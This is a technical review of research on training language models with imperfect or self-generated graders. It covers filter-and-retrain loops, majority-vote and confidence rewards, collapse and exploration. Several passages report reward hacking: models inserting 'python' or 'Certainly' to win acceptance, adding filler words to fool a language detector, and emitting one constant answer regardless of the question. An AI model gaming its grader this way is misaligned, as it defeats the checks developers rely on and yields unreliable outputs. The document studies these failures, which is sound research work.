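If this grader's centre is shifted by 0.05 standard deviations, its effect depends on how many real examples the first model learned from. The model's squared error falls by about two thirds if it learned from 200 examples, but grows to about 2.6 times its starting value if it learned from 2,000. The break-even point is around 730 examples. A grader's past success with a weak model is therefore poor evidence that it will help a better one.

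### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues then tried the method on MNIST handwritten digits, training a small image generator, a variational autoencoder, on only 500 real images. The grader was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and for each digit the loop kept the 10% of generated images that the grader rated most real. With the strongest grader, FID fell quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best after 40 rounds. The same kind of generator reached 17.56 when trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images degraded badly, and with weaker graders the improvement stopped early or reversed.

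The strongest grader was trained on all 60,000 images. Anyone who has those images can get a better result by training on them directly, so the loop is useful mainly when someone else has the data and will only accept or reject outputs. Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the 500 starting images and partly to a systematic error in the grader, which rejected digits in unusual styles more often.

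In their second experiment, they first trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on an eighth of XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles and was retrained on the best eighth of its summaries. Scores rose for several rounds and then stabilised, while an unfiltered loop stayed near its starting score. But the grader scored summaries against the human-written references, as the perfect grader did in Feng and colleagues' summary experiment, so the run doesn't show how a biased grader affects the loop. The clean evidence that a loop converges to a wrong estimate comes from the regression simulation.

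### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Unlike the regression model, which can only move towards or away from a point, a language model can change its wording, format or style, and any of these may affect a grader's score. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this kind in an otherwise correct grader. Their task was long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check. They used online reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps of 256 answers each. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

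| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
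| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the runs into three patterns. Random errors and systematic rejections caused a delay, in which accuracy rose more slowly but approached the same level. One OLMo run was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped, so calling it a delay partly assumes it would have caught up. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" caused a plateau at a lower level. Accepting "python" caused a collapse in quality. Repeats with three random seeds gave the same patterns, as did a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

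When the grader accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from and caused the plateau. A filter-and-retrain loop would instead keep training on effectively unfiltered outputs.

Systematic rejections did far less damage because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects, began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't avoid rejection this way if the grader rejects every answer to a category of questions.

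### Why some triggers are worse than others

With "Certainly", the models put the word before their ordinary working and usually still got the sum right. With "python", they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output. The grader rewarded a whole way of answering, which was useless in the "python" case.

This can reduce a model's accuracy to almost nothing even if the grader accepts every right answer. Suppose a model answers in code 10% of the time and those answers are always wrong. The rest of the time it answers in prose and is right 20% of the time. The grader accepts all the code answers but only the right prose answers, so code makes up 10 of every 28 accepted answers. If the next model picks up the style of its training set but gets no better at arithmetic, it writes code 36% of the time, and its accuracy on new problems drops from 18% to 13%. After three rounds, it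 writes code 93% of the time and its accuracy is about 1%.

In this calculation, the grader's J starts at 0.88 and never becomes negative, because the grader accepts every right answer. The odds recursion wrongly predicts a plateau here because it treats each answer as a separate item that the next model can reproduce, whereas real models learn features that many answers share. If the model learned arithmetic faster than style, accuracy could still rise.

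Egashira and colleagues measure whether a trigger goes with good or bad answers by its conditional advantage. They score each answer with a correct grader, relative to the other answers to the same problem, and average these scores over the answers that contain the trigger. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time accepting everything that contained a different three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

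| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with right answers led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare. Phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common but tended to disappear if they were rare, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, but the run with the rarer "Let me verify" stayed nearly normal, while in the run with the more common "reason step by" the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Each phrase had only one run, so the exact boundary between these outcomes is uncertain.

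The same grader error can affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so rewarding the word had no effect. Accepting near misses only limited the base models' improvement, but it made the instruction-tuned model worse at nearly every tolerance tested.

### What remains of "rate, not fate"

Egashira and colleagues' runs with random errors broadly agree with Rad and colleagues' claim that noise with a positive J affects only the speed of learning, but the runs with systematic errors do not. OLMo lost almost all of its ability when trained with the grader that accepted "reason step by", even though that grader's J was at least 0.84 at the start. With a grader that made random errors and had a J of only 0.5, OLMo reached 87%.

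The two results are compatible because Rad and colleagues modelled only random errors, which give a model nothing to exploit. The predictability of the errors matters more than their number. When Egashira and colleagues applied the "python" rule only 80% of the time, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule.

Lowering a grader's error rate can make the trained model worse. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it harmed the models more, especially OLMo. They suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. Yi and colleagues' theory would predict this, because accepting near misses on only one side moves the centre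 of the accepted range away from the right answer.

### Mixing in a correct grader

A developer who cannot use a correct grader at every step might still be able to use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between the faulty grader and a correct one. When they used the correct grader in one step out of ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed instead. The run that had collapsed still did so, slightly later, but using the correct grader in every second step prevented the collapse.

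In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty grader then accepted every answer, so all the useful training signal came from the correct grader. A high false positive rate late in training can therefore occur alongside good accuracy. The ratios of one in ten and one in two come from a single arithmetic task with planted errors, so they may not hold in other settings. But they do show that a developer who expects a plateau, and plans the number of correct checks accordingly, may have far too few to stop a collapse.

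### Precision in code

Egashira and colleagues trained online, but *The Verifier is the Curriculum* tests grader errors in the filter-and-retrain loop. In its main experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote complete projects for Godot, a game engine, from short descriptions. A strict grader launched each project and accepted it only if the engine reported no errors. A lenient grader only opened and closed the project, which succeeds even when the scripts contain syntax errors.

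The lenient grader accepted 887 of 888 projects, of which only 73 would pass the strict check. Measured against that check, its TPR was 1 and its FPR was over 0.99, so J was almost zero. To compare the graders, the model was trained separately on 67 projects accepted by each, with everything else kept the same. Before training, 8.8% of the model's projects for unfamiliar types of game launched cleanly. After one round, the figure was 13.6% with the strict grader and 8.6% with the lenient one. After three rounds with the strict grader, it was 42.2%.

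The study then measured the harm from wrong acceptances on APPS, a set of programming problems with tests. It trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 programs and varied only the training set's precision, the share of programs that passed every test.

| Correct programs in the training set | Gain in pass@1, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. This pattern is unlikely to be chance, because the results are averages over 23 training runs and 470 test problems. But the models trained for only one round, and the wrong programs were a mix of the model's own failures. The gain may not be proportional to precision when a single mistake recurs every round.

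Wrongly rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on pass@1. When the study hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem and chose the same number of training programs from the rest, pass@1 changed by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the training programs with incorrect ones lowered it by 1.58 points. Generating more candidates did not make up for a poor grader. Going from 8 to 32 candidates per problem added 1.62 points if programs had to pass every test, but had no clear effect if the grader accepted only partly correct ones.

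Which of the two errors does more harm seems to depend on the training method. When the study repeated the comparison with GRPO, using graders with equal J, wrongly rejecting a quarter of the correct programs now did more harm during training than wrongly accepting a quarter of the incorrect ones. This fits the fact that only GRPO penalises rejected answers. On new problems the difference was 1.9 points in the same direction, but the uncertainty range included zero.

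### Gains that do not carry over

A grader can also look successful on the problems used for training and fail elsewhere. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, studied models that answer questions about images. Each model wrote four answers per question, and a version of Google's Gemini scored them without seeing the answer key. Lin then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train each model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

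On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, one round raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 points on new ones. On MMMU, which covers 30 university subjects, average accuracy over six combinations of model and grader rose 3.52 points on the training questions but fell 1.42 points on new ones, a drop that a developer who checked only the training questions would have missed.

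Lin separates two possible causes. The grader may push the model in a different direction from the one that correct judgements would give, or the correct direction may itself be of little use on new questions. He measures both by the cosine of the angle between training updates. F compares the grader's update with the correct one on the training questions, and T compares the correct updates for training and new questions. The cosine between the grader's update and the one that would help on new questions is then at least

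FT − √(1 − F²) × √(1 − T²)

On MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, which guarantees a positive value, so the update initially moves the model in the right direction. For one combination on MMMU, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, which doesn't guarantee a positive value. The directly measured value was −0.13, so the grader was moving that model in the wrong direction.

However, the grader was not the main problem on MMMU. Even when the preferences came from the answer key, training raised the score by 6.67 points on the training questions but only 0.80 points on new ones.

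Lin's remedy uses a pair of answers only if the grader is at least 90% confident in the preferred one. In one combination, this raised the share of preferred answers that were right from 41% to 64%. It also cut the share of pairs in which the model learned to prefer a wrong answer to a right one from 12.0% to 4.6%. These reversed pairs are especially harmful because at the start of DPO they push the model in exactly the opposite direction to the correct pair. Selecting pairs by the gap between the two scores did not work, since a bad answer can score far above a terrible one.

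With this filter, scores on new MMMU questions rose by an average of 0.98 points. The filter beat unfiltered training in all six combinations, but these combinations shared the same 200 test questions and three base models, and most had a single training run. The differences of one or two points are therefore tentative. The gap between training questions and new ones is better supported.

### Filters that discard valid outputs

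Even when enough good outputs remain, whether a developer can safely reject others depends on which ones the filter rejects. The programming experiment may suggest that rejecting them is safe, but it hid correct programs at random and kept the same number of training examples for each problem. A systematic filter can instead reject every good output of a certain kind.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital or bank that checks synthetic records against its own small collection. Valid records that resemble nothing in the collection look like errors, so the filter removes them. The paper models this as a loop that always keeps the generated points closest to a fixed target. It proves that the average moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, at least as fast as some negative power of the number of rounds. This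 happens even if each model trains on all the data from earlier rounds, which prevents the loss of variance when there is no selection. The theorem covers filters that pull towards a single point. A reference set with some variety of its own would do less damage.

Their experiments used image generators trained on three sets of photographs. They split the real photographs very unevenly into ten local reference sets and selected a quarter of the generated images in each round. The table shows FID after ten rounds.

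| Selection rule | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average local photograph | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the variation among local photographs | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| One averaged reference for all ten sets | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Separate scores from all ten sets, combined | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both local filters did worse than choosing at random. They helped on CelebA, which contains only faces, perhaps because a local set of faces is more representative of the rest. For the last two rows, Qiao and colleagues used methods that combine information from all ten sets without exchanging the photographs. These methods did best on every dataset, although the images were still poor. The table gives one figure per method, so small differences may be noise, but the gap between local and combined references is large.

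### Accepted improvements that add up to a loss

A developer might hope to rule out all of these problems by testing each new model and keeping it only if it scores better than the last. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that this is not enough. In their example, a program has to solve 2k tasks, and a test counts how many it solves within a time limit. The program's true score counts every task that it would eventually solve. With ten tasks, a sequence of updates could look like this:

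| Round | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another slow solution. The test score rises with every update, from 0 to 5 overall, so the developer accepts them all, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. The test measures what it measures accurately and nobody is trying to cheat it, but each accepted model is guaranteed to be better only on the measured score.

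The proof shows that such a sequence exists, not that real models tend to follow one. The example also assumes a test that misses exactly the ability each update removes. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short time limit for routine rounds and occasionally retesting with a much longer one, which would reveal the lost solutions in this example. They leave open how much ability a model could lose between the longer tests if the process that proposes updates adapts to their timing.

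## Models that grade their own outputs

A model can also grade its own outputs. The developer then doesn't need an answer key, a test suite or human raters, but systematic errors are likely because a model's most confident wrong answers are often its most frequent ones. Its grades can still contain useful information, especially early in training.

### Votes, confidence and self-judgement

The most common method is a majority vote, in which the developer samples several answers to a problem and treats the most frequent final answer as correct. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the majority answer and 0 to the rest. This works when correct samples share a final answer and the wrong ones differ from each other, because the right answer can then be the most frequent even if most samples are wrong.

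Other methods reward confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several of these rewards:

| Reward | What scores highly |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform, averaged over the answer |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, averaged over the answer |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens |
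| Probability | A high probability of the whole answer |

Rewards based on a model's confidence are informative if the model is more confident when it is right. Whether it is depends on the task. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, perplexity, another measure of confidence, was useless for choosing between eigenvalue solutions.

The model can also judge its answers directly, by reading one of its own solutions in a new prompt and deciding whether it is correct. This helps most when checking is easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, for instance, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression can take a long search, but checking one takes a single calculation.

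### How a vote changes the answer to one problem

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority answer is right 73% of the time with nine samples, 88% with 33 and 98% with 101. If the developer trains only on samples that match the majority answer, and retraining is perfect, the next model will always give that answer. With 101 samples, this will almost certainly correct the model, but if the model starts out wrong 60% of the time, it will almost certainly make the error permanent.

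When the vote is right, the grader accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so J is 1 for that problem. When the vote is wrong, the grader rejects every right answer and J is negative.

He et al. analyze training in which a KL penalty with weight β limits how much each round changes the model. If training reached its optimum before the next vote, each round would multiply the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). The table uses a factor of 2 and assumes enough samples for the leading answer to win every vote. On the first problem, the right answer starts with a probability of 60%. On the second, a wrong answer starts at 45%, the right answer starts at 35%, and other answers share the remaining 20%.

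| Round | Problem 1: right answer | Problem 2: leading wrong answer | Problem 2: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 75% | 62% | 24% |
| 2 | 86% | 77% | 15% |
| 3 | 92% | 87% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 2% |

Average accuracy rises from 47.5% to about 50%, but on the second problem, the chance that 32 samples include the right answer drops from almost 100% to 53%.

He and colleagues give a theorem that the winning answer's share approaches 1, assuming that the same answer keeps winning and that its share rises with every update. Those assumptions don't quite guarantee the result, because a share can keep rising and still level off below 1. The theorem's rate also assumes that training reaches its optimum each round, while real runs usually make one small update per vote. Training still moves the model toward the winning answer, so if each problem developed separately,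 accuracy on the training problems would end up equal to the share of problems on which the right answer led at the start.

### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward, using 32 answers to each of 16 problems per update. They trained it separately on three sets of maths problems and measured its average accuracy on three other competition tests. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training.

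On two of the sets, 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from older AIME competitions, the best results from self-grading essentially matched those from training on true answers. On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy with true answers, and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The self-graded model trained on MATH also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

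During the collapse, the majority-vote reward suddenly jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting version. It produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Always giving the same answer earns the highest possible reward because every answer matches the majority.

The single-problem calculation predicts instead that the model will settle on the answer it initially gave most often to each problem, which would leave the easier problems solved. But a network uses the same parameters for every problem, and "always give this answer" is a simple rule that earns full reward on all of them. As with the "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the model learns a way of answering that carries over from one problem to others.

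Shafayat and colleagues tested several ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled validation set. Setting aside 1% of DAPO was enough, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on every test.
- They took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
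- They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data and did about as well as one trained with true answers on the full set.

The last method does not need an answer key, because the size of the majority worked as a measure of difficulty. Early stopping still needs some known correct answers, because the reward is highest during the collapse.

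### More problems can make the loop less stable

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They adjusted the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through DAPO. Sampling 32 answers per problem led to earlier collapse, even though a larger sample identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably.

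The number of different problems mattered more. Each run used a random subset of DAPO. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Repeats with three random seeds gave the same result for 32 and 512 problems. Less training doesn't explain why the smaller sets were stable, since every run had exactly 600 updates.

This fits a result from Shafayat and colleagues, whose model did not collapse when they trained it on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that a model can quickly settle on an answer to each of a few problems, after which all its samples earn the same reward and the updates stop. With a steady supply of new problems, the model keeps earning rewards for any general rule that makes its answers agree. Measurements by He and colleagues offer some support, because training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as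 far from its starting version as training on 32. A twofold difference alone doesn't explain why one run collapsed and the other did not.

He et al. trained a model on 32 problems, using its own majority answers as the training signal. They chose problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two separate competition tests still improved. Majority voting therefore seems safest for adapting a model to a small set of problems, as TTRL was designed to do.

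### Confidence rewards fail in their own ways

He and colleagues also compared majority voting with the four confidence rewards in the table above. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.003%. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the advantage of short answers, but they made the model repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Training with self-certainty or majority voting degraded most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

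In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models for longer, on 1,024 problems at a time, and the self-certainty reward led to collapse in every setting they tested. The two results are compatible, since He and colleagues tuned each reward separately and found that the choice affected when the model collapsed but not whether it did.

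To test whether confidence corrects errors, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 individual maths problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level reward. The model's most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether or not it was right.

### The starting model matters

Results from one family of models may not carry over to another. In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, only the Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining improved under majority voting. A general Qwen model with three billion parameters improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 updates as it converged towards a single output. The Llama models they tested did not improve.

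Rahman and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions to 43,500 problems, before applying reinforcement learning. The model improved under majority voting when the worked solutions included full reasoning, but not when they included only the final solutions to the same problems. They argue that the full reasoning helped by teaching the model to write steps that support its answers, as judged by another language model. But the examples with full reasoning also contained almost four times as many tokens, so the experiment supports the training method more strongly than it supports this explanation.

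He et al. use the collapse to test how suitable a model is for ordinary reinforcement learning. They train the model with majority votes and count the updates until less than 1% of the rewards match those from true answers. The seven models tested took between 14 and 195 updates. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true answers, and testing all seven took less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. Seven models are too few to establish the exact relationship.

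### Three regimes of exploration

Developers often try to prevent collapse with exploration, which means adding a term to the reward or training loss that keeps several answers in use. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how much exploration is needed.

They consider one problem with n possible answers, where the model gives answer i with probability p_i. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is also p_i. Exploration pulls every probability towards 1/n, and the exploration coefficient c sets the strength of this pull. The logit of each answer, the score from which the model computes its probability, then changes at the rate

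p_i × (p_i − S) + c × (1/n − p_i)

Here S is the sum of the squared probabilities, which equals the average reward. The first term favours answers with above-average reward, and the second reduces any probability above 1/n.

Suppose the leading answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

The right-hand side is 1/n when the leader is no more common than the others. It reaches its maximum of n/(4(n − 1)) when M is one half. These two values divide the possible outcomes into three regimes. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28:

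| Exploration coefficient | What happens with ten answers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | One answer takes over. At c = 0.05, it ends with 95% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.28 | The start decides. At c = 0.2, a leader above 24% grows to 76%, while one below 24% falls to 10% |
| Above 0.28 | All ten answers end with 10% |

Exploration requires the smallest coefficient early in training. A coefficient of 0.18 is enough to stop a leading answer that has 20% of the probability, but one with 40% requires 0.27. As the number of possible answers grows, the lower boundary approaches zero and the upper boundary approaches one quarter.

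Below the lower boundary, the answer that starts with the highest probability wins from almost every starting point. The reward and the exploration term treat all answers alike, so two answers with equal probabilities stay equal. One answer therefore can't overtake another, because their probabilities would first have to become equal and would then stay equal. Exploration can keep a right answer available, but it can't make that answer win if another started with a higher probability.

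This argument leaves out sampling noise and treats each problem separately. In one experiment, Hwang and Hwang trained a small Qwen model on 64 multiple-choice questions, and its answers to most questions settled on the same letter. Some answers switched letters even after they had collapsed, which can't happen under the theory for a single problem.

### Where to add the exploration bonus

The boundaries also depend on the reward. With ten answers and groups of 16 samples, they are about 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority-vote reward, and 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward measured within the same groups. A coefficient that works for the agreement reward may be far too small for the majority-vote reward.

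One common form of exploration gives a bonus to rare answers. If N of the G samples in a group give the same answer, each of them receives c × ln(G/N). Near collapse, one sample typically differs from the other G − 1. The majority answer earns 1 more in voting reward, while the bonus favours the rare answer by c × ln(G − 1). To prevent collapse, c must therefore exceed

1 / ln(G − 1)

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which triples the voting reward's advantage when seven answers match and one differs. The threshold stays at 0.51 if the developer adds the bonus before dividing, because the division scales both parts equally, but it rises to 1.55 near collapse if the developer adds the bonus afterwards.

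Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 updates without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems counted in their measure had collapsed, meaning at least 95% of the samples with an answer gave the same one. A bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced the share of collapsed problems to less than 2% in all six runs. The same bonus after the division barely helped, as the theory predicts.

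Keeping more answers available reduced accuracy on a single attempt:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority vote, no bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

Training without the bonus made the model much better at producing its most common answer on the first attempt, while training with the bonus barely improved single attempts but let the model find a right answer to many more problems within 32 attempts. A developer with a good grader could use those extra right answers. But when a separate reward model chose one of the 32 answers, the untrained model did better than both trained models on these problems.

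### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised the share of MATH-500 problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was correct from 66.4% to 85.2%. Voting could not have raised this share if the model had settled on its initial most common answer to every problem. They explain the improvement by looking at the whole batch of problems that the model learns from in each update.

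One study calculated the directions in which majority-vote rewards and true-answer rewards would move the same model on the same samples. For five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected directions were the same within measurement error. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in its answers, because the other problems in the batch also moved the shared parameters. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

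This works only if the errors differ from problem to problem. Useful changes that many problems share add up in proportion to the batch size B, while unrelated errors partly cancel and grow only with its square root. Wilson and colleagues measure the misdirected part of an update relative to the true-answer update:

R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of problems where the majority answer is wrong, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the true-answer gradient for one problem. The average alignment between problems is ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the true-answer gradients.

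Suppose 30% of the majority answers are wrong, the two sizes are equal and ρ_g is 0.022, which is close to a measured value. If the errors are unrelated, R is about 0.21 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.07 for a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the true-answer gradients, the larger batch reduces R only from 0.35 to 0.31.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors of majority voting were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. To test the effect of alignment directly, Wilson and colleagues took the true rewards for another model's answers and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule that targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the true-answer update, where 1 means the same direction.

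| Flipped rewards | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are estimation error. Flipping rewards at random shrinks the expected update by the factor 1 − 2ε, which is the grader's J, but doesn't change its direction. Here ε is now the share of flipped rewards. Flipping rewards based on output length soon turned the update in the wrong direction. Random and systematic errors therefore have different effects within a single update as well as over many rounds.

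Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. After training, it was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as would be expected from resampling an unchanged model. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the model must have improved on them through what it learned from other problems.

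True answers still worked better than voting. On all of MATH-500, the share of problems with a correct majority among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors from successive updates were also slightly correlated, so they added up faster than independent errors would. The study followed these errors for only nine updates, while the collapses in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments came after hundreds. Cancelling errors can therefore explain the early gains, but they don't make it safe to repeat the training many times.

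The two studies disagree about fixed votes. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model gave a trained model updates that were much less useful than those from its current version's votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes gave similar final accuracy and more stable training. Both could be right, since the model may learn less from fixed votes at each step but cannot change them to match its own answers.

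### A guarantee for self-verification

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive error bounds for models that repeatedly train on generated data. In their theory, errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but a model can prevent this by filtering outputs with its own confidence scores, even if all its training data is synthetic.

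No guarantee that limits a self-trained model's errors can hold for every model and task. Suppose two tasks have the same questions but different right answers, and a model behaves identically on both. Its confidence filter accepts the same outputs for both tasks, although those outputs may be right for one and wrong for the other. Bounding the errors therefore requires assuming either that the model starts close enough to the right answers or that its confidence is related to correctness.

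Experiments show that neither assumption is safe to make by default. In the OLMo-2 study, filtering text by the model's own perplexity at best prevented a small loss. The confidence rewards that He and colleagues tested eventually damaged the model, though online training optimises confidence much harder than a filter does. Preventing error growth is also a weaker result than improving the model.

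Another approach makes the vote less dependent on a question's wording. In Co-Reward, as He and colleagues describe it, the model answers both the original question and a rephrased version. An answer earns one reward for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one. A wrong answer that wins only because of the original wording earns half the full reward. If the same misunderstanding affects both versions, the wrong answer still wins both votes.

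### The gap between generating and judging

Self-grading can raise accuracy on a set of problems only if a model's judgements are better than its average output. Researchers call this the generation–verification gap. One simple measure is the share of right answers among those the model accepts, minus the share among everything it generates. If a fraction g of all outputs is right and the grader accepts a fraction A of them, then

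gap = g × (1 − g) × J / A

In the example with 8,000 maths answers, 40% of the answers were correct (g = 0.4). The judge accepted 48% of all the answers (A = 0.48), and its acceptance rate was 70 percentage points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones (J = 0.7). As a result, 75% of the accepted answers were correct, which is 35 percentage points more than before filtering. An imperfect judge can still raise the share of correct answers, as long as J is positive.

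Shafayat and colleagues expect voting to remain useful as long as this gap stays positive, but voting itself closes the gap. In the two-problem example, 60% of the model's answers to the first problem are right at the start, compared with 100% of the answers the vote accepts, so the gap is 40 points. After five rounds, it is two points. On the second problem, the gap is negative from the start because the vote accepts none of the right answers. Once all samples agree on every problem, the vote accepts every answer and provides no more information, even if half of the answers are wrong.

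Training a model directly on its own judgements can stay stable for longer if judging uses a skill that generating does not. He et al. tested this on Countdown puzzles with the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3. Each model wrote solutions to 4,000 training puzzles and judged them itself. Both reached higher accuracy than with an entropy reward. The clearest sign of trouble came around update 200, when more of the judgements became wrong as the model began to exploit its own judge. Judging accuracy then partly recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

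How well the model judged outputs depended on how well it followed instructions. The smaller base model improved with only one of two judging prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from over 60% accuracy to over 80%.

He et al. class this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right. They argue that the reliability of external graders, such as compilers and proof checkers, does not change as a model improves. That is true of a compiler, but in this experiment the model judged its own solutions, so every update could change how well it checked the next one.

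## How real and accumulated data stabilise the loop

Most of the loops described so far discard each training set once the next one is ready. A developer can instead keep the old data or add data from outside the loop in every round. Either choice limits how much errors build up, even without a grader, but neither guarantees that the model improves.

### Replacing, accumulating and mixing

In the bell-curve loop, a developer who replaces the data every round lets the sampling errors pile up.

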